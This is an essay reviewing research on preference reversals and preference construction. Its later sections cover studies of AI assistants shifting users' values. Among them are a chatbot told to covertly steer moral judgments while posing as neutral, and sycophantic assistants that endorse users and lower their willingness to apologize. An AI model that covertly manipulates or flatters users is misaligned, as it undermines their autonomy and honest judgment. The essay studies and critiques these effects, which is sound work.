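In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave students pairs of bets like this one:

- The likely bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

In one experiment, students chose between a likely win and a long shot in several pairs of bets, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The average payoffs in one pair were almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94. Someone who prefers the likely bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the likely bet, a pattern researchers call preference reversal. Few students made the opposite switch, so carelessness alone can't explain the pattern.

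Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where players staked their own money. When players chose the likely bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 81% of the time.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear in a proper economic experiment. In 1979, they listed 13 possible explanations and designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. One explanation was that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, and participants might expect psychologists to deceive them. Participants whose answers affected their pay still put a higher price on the long shot in about 70% of the cases where they had chosen the likely bet.

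A reversal could mean that people's preferences run in a circle, or that they price one of the bets wrongly. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested these explanations by adding a fixed sum of cash as a third option. Suppose someone chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot above $3.85 and the likely bet below it. They then choose between each bet and $3.85 in cash. If they take the cash instead of the long shot, they have overpriced the long shot. If they take the likely bet instead of the cash, they have underpriced the likely bet. If they do neither, their preferences run in a circle, because they prefer the likely bet to the long shot, the long shot to the cash, and the cash to the likely bet.

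Only 10% of the reversals involved circular preferences. In about two thirds, people had overpriced the long shot and priced the likely bet consistently with their choices. Tversky and colleagues attributed the overpricing to compatibility, meaning that people setting a price give extra weight to the amounts they could win because a price is also an amount of money. When choosing, people pay more attention to the chance of winning. Gold and List's logical model also covers reversals, treating them as cases where people apply different principles first.

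Calling the long shot "overpriced" judges prices by choices. The data show that a person's prices conflict with their choices between bets and cash, but someone who trusted the prices could equally call the choices mistaken.

### Constructed or discovered

Slovic and others concluded that people often have no ranking of the bets until someone asks for one. They construct a preference in response to the question, and the form of the question influences which preference they construct. Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated this in 1990 with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls balls and strikes as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third, who represents the constructive view, says they are nothing until he calls them.

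Plott proposed the opposite view, the discovered preference hypothesis, in 1996. He held that people have consistent preferences all along but, as he and Mikhail Myagkov wrote a year later, "such preferences only become known to the individual with thought and experience". First answers to an unfamiliar question may therefore be poor evidence of what someone wants. With practice, feedback and something at stake, the answers should become stable, however the question is asked.

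The two views have different implications for someone whose answers conflict. If they have a preference to discover, more thought should bring them closer to it, and they should reach the same preference however they resolve the conflict. If they are constructing a preference, more thought may remove the conflict, but the result may depend just as much on how they got there.

Experiments with repeated choices partly support Plott's view. In 1996, James Cox and Grether found that the usual pattern of reversals disappeared after people priced bets in several rounds of an auction. But in 2009, Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer found that market experience could also produce reversals in the other direction, in which people chose the long shot but priced the likely bet higher. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviewed several experiments in which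 people faced the same gambles repeatedly. Their choices generally moved towards the standard theory of rational choice, though in some cases only if they saw how the gambles turned out. Substantial departures from the theory usually remained.

Each view may be right about some preferences. A frequent gambler may know what a bet is worth to them, while someone who has never considered moving abroad may have no settled idea of how much pay would make up for leaving friends behind.

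### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed that a set of answers can be consistent and still depend on an arbitrary number. They presented 55 business students with six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it.

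Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The arbitrary number influenced how much they would pay for everything, but their sense of which product was better kept the prices in a sensible order.

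In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues played students an unpleasant noise, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would do it for 50. The students then named the payment they would need. The first group asked for about 40 cents on average, and the second for about 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness. People fit later answers to their first one, so the differences between answers make sense even if the first answer was arbitrary.

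The size of the effect is in doubt. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects of this kind in 2012. In a 2014 repetition of the noise experiment, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found a much smaller effect than in the original. An obviously random number may influence people less than the keyboard prices suggest.

Even so, a test of consistency can't detect the effect found in the experiments. A test like the one Choi and colleagues linked to household wealth checks for conflicts between a person's choices, and there are none whether a student pays $56 for a keyboard and $40 for a trackball or pays $16 and $10. A person who begins a conversation with an arbitrary figure in mind, or hears one from a facilitator, can likewise reach a consistent position that depends on that figure.

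### Giving up a price or a choice

A preference reversal can cost people money, much as circular preferences cost the job candidate. Suppose someone chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but prices the likely bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for $6, let them swap it for the likely bet, and then buy the likely bet back for $3.50, leaving them with no bet and $2.50 less than they started with.

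In 1990, Ruey-Ling Chu and Yun-Peng Chu turned the money-pump argument into an experiment by putting students through trades of this kind. The students' preference reversals disappeared after at most three rounds of trading. This fits Arkes and colleagues' finding that nobody has shown people continually losing money this way.

The person in the example could stop the losses by asking less for the long shot, by asking more for the likely bet, or by refusing the swap and keeping the long shot. A fall in reversals therefore doesn't show which answer people changed. In 2003, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that people exposed to such trades mostly changed their prices, especially for the long shot, and left their choices between bets alone. This agrees with Tversky and colleagues' conclusion that reversals come mainly from overpricing the long shot.

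People also revise prices in ordinary markets, but not always because they have learned what something is worth to them. Graham Loomes, Starmer and Robert Sugden ran repeated auctions for lotteries and reported in 2003 that participants tended to move their bids towards the previous round's market price, an effect they called shaping. A bet's market price depends on what other people would pay, so it is a poor guide to how much a particular person should enjoy taking the risk. If everyone moves towards that price, their answers will become more stable and more alike, just as they would if everyone were discovering a preference.

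In these experiments, people resolved the conflict by changing their prices rather than their choices. That doesn't mean choices are a more reliable guide in general. People can revise a price by any amount, but they can only change a choice between two bets by switching to the other one. They may also feel more committed to a bet they picked than to a number they had to make up.

### How Savage changed his mind

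Another line of research shows people a rule of rational choice that they have broken. It goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who broke one of his own rules. The French economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. One can describe them as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
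| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. His sure-thing principle requires people to ignore outcomes that are the same whichever option they pick. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Without those tickets, the choice between Gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage should therefore have preferred either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4.

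When he set the gambles out by ticket, Savage decided that he really preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". But he could have satisfied the principle by reversing either preference. He asked himself whether he would trade an outright gift of $500,000 for a good chance of $2,500,000, and decided he would not. If he had started from his preference for Gamble 4, he might have reasoned that he was willing to risk $500,000 for five times as much, and switched to Gamble 2. His preferences would then have been just as consistent, but with the opposite attitude to risk.

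### When people approve the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people see their own violations of choice rules as errors. They recruited 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University, and showed them six rules before any gambles. The rules used coloured circles to stand for unspecified lotteries. One rule was transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another says that anyone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from just A and B. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision might affect their pay.

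In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which the researchers had selected because people tend to break the rules on them. Approving a rule had no detectable effect on whether people followed it.

Participants then saw each conflict on a single screen, with the rule next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. In 47% of the 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they only dropped the rule. They left 37% unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes, and that the mistake is usually in the choice.

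To check whether people would follow any rule an experimenter put in front of them, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one requiring a person who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A. Participants accepted only about 10% of these. When their choices broke an opposite rule they had accepted, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20%. The content of the rule clearly mattered, but some people changed their choices to fit a rule that Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to be unattractive.

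The difference disappeared in an online version with 500 participants, which tested only independence, a rule closely related to Savage's principle. When participants' choices conflicted with the rule, they changed them to fit it 31% of the time, the same rate as for the rule's opposite. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices more often (36%) than they dropped the independence rule (17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who revise their choices are always the ones who have thought hardest about the rule, although Nielsen and Rehbeck stress that this is only a correlation.

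In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data. The original analysis pooled all the conflicts, so it gave more weight to people who had many of them and to rules that more lotteries tested. Bayle and colleagues corrected for repeated answers from the same person and looked at each rule separately. People were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit the real rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the one about removing an unchosen option. For some of the others, few people had accepted and broken the opposite rule, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

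They then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only the rule about removing an option. People who had accepted and broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for people who had accepted and broken its opposite. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. The effect therefore holds for this rule but is much smaller online. About half of the new participants also accepted the opposite rule, up from 12% in the laboratory, which suggests that many had not thought through what they were accepting.

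Bayle and colleagues also noticed that the original lotteries allowed several ways to repair the same conflict, which they call "reconciliation paths". When a participant's choice between A and B clashed with several other choices that included a third option, the participant could change either the one choice or the several others. Bayle and colleagues altered the lotteries so that each conflict stood alone. This made revisions easier to interpret, but it also removed the overlapping conflicts in which the order of repairs is most likely to matter.

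### When nobody states the rule

A person who has just approved a rule may feel bound to follow it. Benjamin and colleagues avoided this by never stating a rule. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments and presented the same investments in several ways. One version might show a gamble in two stages, with a 50% chance at each, while another showed only the overall probabilities.

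If a student chose differently in two versions, the computer later showed both choices and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices or the choices should be the same. Students who said they should be the same then picked which choice to keep. They could also change their minds and keep both, or reverse both. If a student's choices formed a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, the computer prompted them to rank the options, but they could refuse.

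Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider some pairs of choices that already agreed. The 237 students who attended a second session two to four weeks later removed 46.0% of the inconsistencies they saw and revised 72.9% of the circles. They changed only 1.9% of the pairs that agreed, so they rarely changed an answer merely because they were asked about it again. Between their first answers and the end of the second session, inconsistencies between versions fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and circles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

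One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment at age 35, even though the options at 50 were the same. Students did this in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. If they had just been making all their answers match, this inconsistency should have declined too. Some people may think an opportunity they passed up is a good reason to choose differently.

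Students explained 45.7% of their revisions by saying they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% by saying that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both reasons as signs that students accepted the underlying rule, since answering questions might have helped them understand their preferences. But one would also expect the second reason from people who were constructing a preference as they answered.

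When students left an inconsistency in place, their most common reason was that the situations really were different (56.8%). When their choices formed a circle and they refused to rank the options, they mostly gave other reasons. In 45.6% of these cases they didn't know which option they preferred, and in 13.8% they found ranking extremely hard. Only 15.0% of refusals were because the options seemed equally good. A procedure that required a ranking would have produced one from these students too, without showing that they had been unable to decide.

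### When people can see a reason to break the rule

Benjamin and colleagues suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design made the rules look too good. A short, simple rule can be very appealing when nothing reminds people why they might want to break it. In Allais's gambles, for example, someone might want to break the rule because they dread ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $500,000. The opposite rules don't correct for this, because they don't give people reasons to break the original ones.

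In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against Savage's principle and found that few changed their choices. Their experiment had only 29 participants and no real money. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, returned to the question with 147 participants and real payments. They had people make choices like Allais's, showed them statements challenging those particular choices, and then let them revise. Many kept their original choices. In a later experiment, published in 2025, they again found that violations of the principle persisted.

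Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, combined the two approaches. Like Nielsen and Rehbeck, they presented rules before choices, but they called them "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules" and left out the opposite rules, which might have made the real ones look better by comparison. They also set out the lotteries so that people could see what they would miss in each case. In these three, the computer picks one of the columns at random:

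| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who wants to avoid regret might choose lottery Y over lottery X, so they don't get €5 when they could have had €14. They might choose Z over Y, so they don't get €3 when they could have had €9. But between X and Z they might choose X, because with Z they could miss out on €24. These preferences form a circle, and the person can explain each of them. In an earlier experiment with similar lotteries, 21 of 100 participants chose in this circular pattern.

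Herweg and colleagues tested four rules on 237 students in Bonn. The students accepted them 61% of the time on average, compared with 85% in Ohio. Everyone then reviewed all their choices, whether or not they had broken a rule. The researchers classed a violation as a mistake if the student ended up accepting and following the rule, and as intentional if the student ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these descriptions were intentional.

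Much of the apparent conflict with Nielsen and Rehbeck's result comes from whom each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed conflicts only to people who had accepted the rule. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at such people, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. For transitivity, it fell from 73% to 43%. Showing people what they might regret seems to have mattered less. Another 112 students saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, and the intentional shares were similar for the three rules these students broke.

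The classification also required little evidence to call a violation intentional. A student who rejected a rule at the outset, broke it and then changed nothing counted as breaking it intentionally. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the student had rejected the rule from the start. Many of these students may have known what they were doing, but a tired student who clicked through the last stage would have been classified the same way.

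### How the screens made it easy to revise or to refuse

These experiments differ in how they presented a conflict and in what a person had to do to keep it.

| Experiment | When people saw the rule | What they read about the conflict | How they could keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, laboratory | Before choosing | The rule would have chosen differently | Leave the screen unchanged |
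| Nielsen and Rehbeck, online; Bayle and colleagues | Before choosing | Questions about keeping the rule and keeping the choices | Answer that they want to keep both |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Never | "In one question you chose… but in another…" | Say that different choices make sense, and give a reason |
| Humphrey and Kruse | After choosing | Statements challenging the choice | Decline to revise |
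| Herweg and colleagues | Before choosing | What the "choice assistant" would have chosen | Leave the choices unchanged |

All of the experiments let people keep the conflict, but the effort involved varied. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory version, people could keep it by doing nothing, while in their online version they had to answer either way. In Herweg and colleagues' experiment, students had to click a button labelled "Make Changes" before they could alter anything. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants kept 47% of conflicts with independence in the laboratory and 40% online, a small difference that may be due to chance. The two versions also differed in other ways, so comparing them is only a rough test of whether the default matters.

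Small differences in wording may matter too. Nielsen and Rehbeck describe their wording as neutral, but Herweg and colleagues point out that it told participants their choices were "inconsistent with" the rule. Benjamin and colleagues regret using "but" in their question, because it hints that the student made an error, and they recommend "and" instead. They also used the same letters for matching options in different versions, which may have suggested that students should pick the same letter each time. None of these experimenters randomly assigned people to different wordings to measure the effect.

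The studies also differed in the order in which they showed people their conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck randomized it, and Herweg and colleagues did so separately for each student. Benjamin and colleagues' program followed the order in which the student had made the original choices. The studies by Humphrey and Kruse and by Bayle and colleagues each tested a single rule, so they had no order of rules to vary. Randomizing keeps any one order from biasing the average, but measuring the effect of order requires comparing where people end up under different orders.

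Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced a conflict with a given rule and 40% the last time, though this difference could be chance. In a version that charged people $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, the share rose from 33% to 65%. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect fatigue. If they are right, the order in which a helper presents a long list of conflicts influences which ones a person resolves.

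### Correcting a mistake or yielding to the procedure

When shown that their answers conflict, people may change one because they realize they made a mistake, but also because they feel awkward about being inconsistent, assume the experimenter knows best, or want to get rid of the message on the screen. A high revision rate therefore doesn't show that they were correcting mistakes. A low rate is ambiguous too, because people may keep a conflict on principle, because they don't understand it, or because they are tired.

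Comparisons can rule out some explanations. The pairs of choices that already agreed show that Benjamin and colleagues' students did not change their answers every time someone asked about them. But those screens didn't suggest an error, so they don't show how students would react to a false suggestion of one. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a closer test of this, and their online participants gave way to the bad rule as often as to the good one. Students' own accounts are less helpful. In Benjamin and colleagues' experiment, students explained only about 1% of their revisions by saying they had chosen what the experimenters wanted, but people may not notice such an influence or admit to it.

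Repeating the session later is a better test. If students had revised their answers only to make them consistent, they would have had no particular reason to revise them the same way a few weeks later. Benjamin and colleagues found that students' first answers in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time, and their revised answers 72.2% of the time. This is some evidence that students were moving towards preferences they already had. However, the increase is modest, and both sessions used the same procedure. If that procedure pushed students in a particular direction, it would have done so both times, which would also have increased agreement.

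A stronger test would take similar people with the same conflict and vary the order in which they reconsider their answers. One group might first reconsider the price they put on a bet, and another the choice they made. Weeks later, both groups would answer again without any prompting. If people are discovering a preference they already had, the two groups should give much the same answers. A lasting difference between the groups would mean that the order had helped to construct the preference.

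Benjamin and colleagues looked for a way of presenting an investment that would get students to make straight away the choice they would settle on after reconsidering. They expected students to revise towards the choices they had made in the simpler versions, but found no sign of this. None of the seven versions reliably predicted students' final choices.

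## How conversations with AI assistants shift the values people report

In the experiments on gambles and investments, the researchers decided in advance what every screen would show. A conversation with an AI assistant has no fixed script, so the assistant has more chances to affect where a person ends up. Take the person with a better-paid job offer in another city, whose partner would rather stay. An assistant can affect their path through:

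- Which conflict it raises first. It might start with the pay and the partner, or with the new job title and the friends the person would leave behind.
- Which considerations it mentions. It can bring up the partner's career or leave it out.
- How much space it gives each consideration. In Gold and List's model, stressing a consideration can change the path just as raising it earlier can.
- Whose first answer it builds on. If the person opens with "I think I should take it", the assistant can treat that as settled or examine it.
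- When it stops. Someone who stops once one principle has given them an answer may never notice another principle that conflicts with it.

Experimenters have mostly measured the combined result of these choices. A facilitator's directional effect is how far it shifts people towards one conclusion, on average, compared with having no facilitator.

### A thinking partner that gives no advice

Rahman and colleagues tested assistants that were supposed to leave the decision to the user. They measured the values of 200 adults in the United States three times in a session of about half an hour. Each time, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In each dilemma, someone's own interests conflicted with their ties to other people. One dilemma was the job offer. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become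 a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability had signed a tenancy agreement two hours away.

Participants encountered AI only at the second dilemma. The researchers randomly assigned 150 participants to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 to each. The other 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words, drawn from the same three models, that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The researchers told the models to act as "a thinking partner", to recommend nothing and to leave the question open. They did not name any values in these instructions. Every conversation began with the same message, which asked for the main things to weigh. Participants could not edit this message, so they could not open with a view that the model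 might simply agree with. They then typed whatever they liked, and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

The questionnaire described people with various priorities, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. It followed the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in sorting values into four groups. Openness to Change (O) includes independence, Self-Enhancement (E) includes achievement and power, Conservation (C) includes tradition and security, and Self-Transcendence (T) is concern for others. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their score for each group. They then calculated

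personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10,

where the weights are the numbers of questions in each group. A score of zero means that a person gives personal and social values equal weight.

All four groups started slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second dilemma, personal focus had risen more among people who talked with an AI than among people who read the text, by 0.43 for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These effects are 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and the differences between the three models could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues note that exercises designed to change people's values have had effects of about this size.

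The rise came mainly from Self-Enhancement. Participants gave more importance to success, while their unadjusted ratings for Self-Transcendence barely changed, so concern for others made up a smaller share of the total.

These figures compare conversations with an assistant to fixed AI text, not to having no help, so they don't quite measure an assistant's directional effect. They leave out any shift the fixed text also caused.

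The shift had mostly disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone considered without AI. The differences from the reading group were then between −0.06 and 0.08. Between the second and third questionnaires, the scores of people who had talked with a model fell by 0.20 to 0.27, while the reading group's rose by 0.11, so about a third of the gap closed because the reading group's scores rose.

A shift that lasts a few minutes can still matter if the person decides during those minutes. Someone who resolves a conflict by giving up whatever matters least to them will use their priorities at the time. If they accept the job during the conversation, they will still have accepted it when their priorities drift back. But the experiment does not show that anyone's decision changed. The researchers did not score which side the advice favoured, and the dilemmas belonged to strangers. People might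 hold on to their priorities more firmly when their own partner is involved, or they might talk for longer and shift more.

The cause is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier tests in which commercial models expressed priorities typical of rich Western countries, where people put more weight on autonomy and achievement. This could explain why models from three companies had much the same effect. But the researchers did not measure how much of each conversation was about, say, the career and how much about the partner, so they can't tell whether the models stressed personal interests. Talking also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading. The extra thinking might have produced the shift by itself, and a conversation with a friend might have done the same.

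The amount of text does not seem to explain it. Claude's first replies had a median of 191 words and Gemini's had 87, but the number of words people received did not predict how far they shifted. Participants also reused words and ideas from their own conversation, so their advice resembled it more than it resembled someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But this reuse did not explain who shifted either.

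People's impressions of the assistant did not clearly predict how much their reported values shifted. Participants rated it on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together these ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which could be chance, although a sample of 150 could miss a weak relationship. Finding an assistant fair and helpful therefore gives a user little reason to conclude that it has not changed their priorities.

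### A chatbot with a hidden direction

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, told a chatbot which way to shift people's moral ratings and to keep that aim secret. They recruited 53 people, average age 23, at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), including a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating an act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them gave a third rating.

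For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act with the person and tried to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below 5. For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In their instructions, Teng and colleagues described the chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it to use questions and comparisons without revealing its aim. To make a judgment harsher, it could ask about foreseeable harm or the duties of someone's role. To make a judgment more lenient, it could ask about the pressure someone was under or whether the consequences could be undone. All of these considerations are relevant, so a chatbot could follow the instructions by choosing which to bring up, without saying anything false.

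For the other four acts, participants chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed for a harsher judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

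The chatbot had less consistent effects on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. Participants found the persuasive and unrelated conversations similarly likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence, but people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

Teng and colleagues' data don't support their further claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The ratings did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and two weeks later. For harsher judgments, they report effect sizes of 1.58 straight after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later, but given the averages and p-values, these numbers appear to be the standard deviations of the changes. Dividing the average changes by them gives effect sizes of 0.79 and 0.65. For more lenient judgments, the same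 calculation gives about 0.6 both times. These are still substantial effects for a five-minute conversation.

As a comparison, the unrelated chats show only that people's ratings stay much the same over five minutes when they talk about something else, not how an even-handed discussion of the same act would affect them. This matters because the chatbot almost always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and any discussion of an act might do the same by reminding people of the other side. Teng and colleagues could have separated the effect of the chatbot's push from the effect of discussion itself by choosing at random, for every act, which direction the chatbot pushed.

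Very high and very low ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, even if nothing has happened in between. Teng and colleagues checked for this using acts that people had rated above 5 before an unrelated chat. Those ratings held steady over the five minutes but fell over the next two weeks. Some of the lasting drop in the lenient direction may therefore be ordinary drift, so the immediate shift is better established than the lasting one.

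The two experiments measured persistence differently, so we can't conclude from them that deliberate persuasion lasts while unintended influence fades. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, so participants could remember the arguments or their last rating. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities after people had read a new dilemma. Someone's verdict on the manager might last two weeks even if the conversation had no lasting effect on how much they value fairness.

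### Opinionated assistants and whether warnings help

Other experimenters have studied assistants that openly take a side. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, which found that people's judgments of moral dilemmas moved towards the advice they received. A model that gives inconsistent advice can therefore push two people with the same question in opposite directions.

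A model can also influence opinions while it helps someone write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

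*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) found similar shifts in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Suggestions that appeared as people typed had more influence than the same suggestions shown as static text. Rahman and colleagues likewise found a larger shift when people talked with a model than when they read fixed text.

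Scientific American reports that participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own opinions. The researchers warned some people before they wrote and others afterwards, but co-author Mor Naaman said that "nothing helped". This may be because people who were warned still didn't know what they would have thought without the assistant, so they couldn't tell how much to correct.

A more specific warning did change how people wrote. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short pieces with AI suggestions. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values. Seeing the chart reduced the AI's share of the final text by an average of 20%.

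However, Gao and colleagues measured how much of the AI's text people used, not whether their opinions changed. People who write more of the text themselves might still adopt the AI's view. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, reuse of the model's words did not explain whose views shifted. The chart was also a poor guide to the suggestions, because it was based on how GPT-4o answered 15 questions from the World Values Survey, and most of the suggestions participants saw were neutral on those values. The chart may have made people warier of AI text in general without helping them spot a bias.

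### Whether a neutral instruction keeps a chatbot neutral

Rahman and colleagues say that a model can move people's preferences even when it is instructed to stay neutral. They cite *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), in which 336 people discussed US defence spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for cutting the budget, one argued for increasing it, and one was instructed to be neutral. All three gave the same facts about the budget, and the two persuasive chatbots both appealed to careful use of public money.

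Participants rated their preference before and after the conversation on a scale from 1 (substantially decrease spending) to 8 (substantially increase it). The average rating fell by 0.44 with the chatbot that argued for cuts and rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for increases. With the neutral chatbot, it fell by 0.25, more than half the drop with the chatbot that argued for cuts.

This is weak evidence that the neutral chatbot moved anyone. After correction for multiple tests, only the people who heard the case for cuts had changed significantly from their own starting point. The study also had no group that thought about the budget without a chatbot. If people become less keen on defence spending when they compare it with schools and hospitals, a conversation with no slant would have lowered the average too.

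Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people moved away from a chatbot whose message clashed with their politics, but their counts offer little support for it. They class 12 of 35 conservatives as favouring higher spending after the case for cuts, compared with 9 of 35 after the neutral conversation. Among liberals, 11% favoured lower spending after the case for increases, compared with 13% after the neutral one.

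### Assistants that agree with the user

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree too readily with its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Reddit users had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. For 51% of the posts, on average, the models said the writer was not at fault.

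The researchers then tested how this affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined being in such a conflict and read either an agreeable reply or one that matched the Reddit verdict. In another, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with either an agreeable or a less agreeable assistant. The agreeable assistant endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

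On a seven-point scale, people who had talked live with the agreeable assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who had talked with the other assistant. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize, put things right or change their behaviour. In the imagined conflicts, both differences were at least twice as large. Yet people rated the agreeable assistant's replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

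The agreeable assistant may have had this effect partly because it was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. An assistant can therefore favour the user's first judgment by never raising the considerations against it.

Both groups talked with an AI, so the experiment compares the effects of two assistants but doesn't show how far either moved people from the view they would otherwise have held. The agreeable assistant may have made people surer of themselves, the other may have made them less sure, or both.

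An assistant's agreement could also make the order of questions matter more for someone whose values conflict. List's model assumes that people treat every answer as settled. Few people do, but an assistant that praises their first answer and builds on it could push them in that direction. Suppose the person with the job offer starts by saying how much the promotion would mean. The assistant agrees and helps them plan the move, so when they bring up their partner, the partner's reluctance looks like an obstacle to the plan. If they had started with their partner, the same assistant might have helped them turn the job down.

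Cheng and colleagues did not test the effect of what people say first. Their participants came with one side of a dispute, and the researchers did not vary their opening messages. Rahman and colleagues deliberately ruled out this effect by giving everyone the same opening message.

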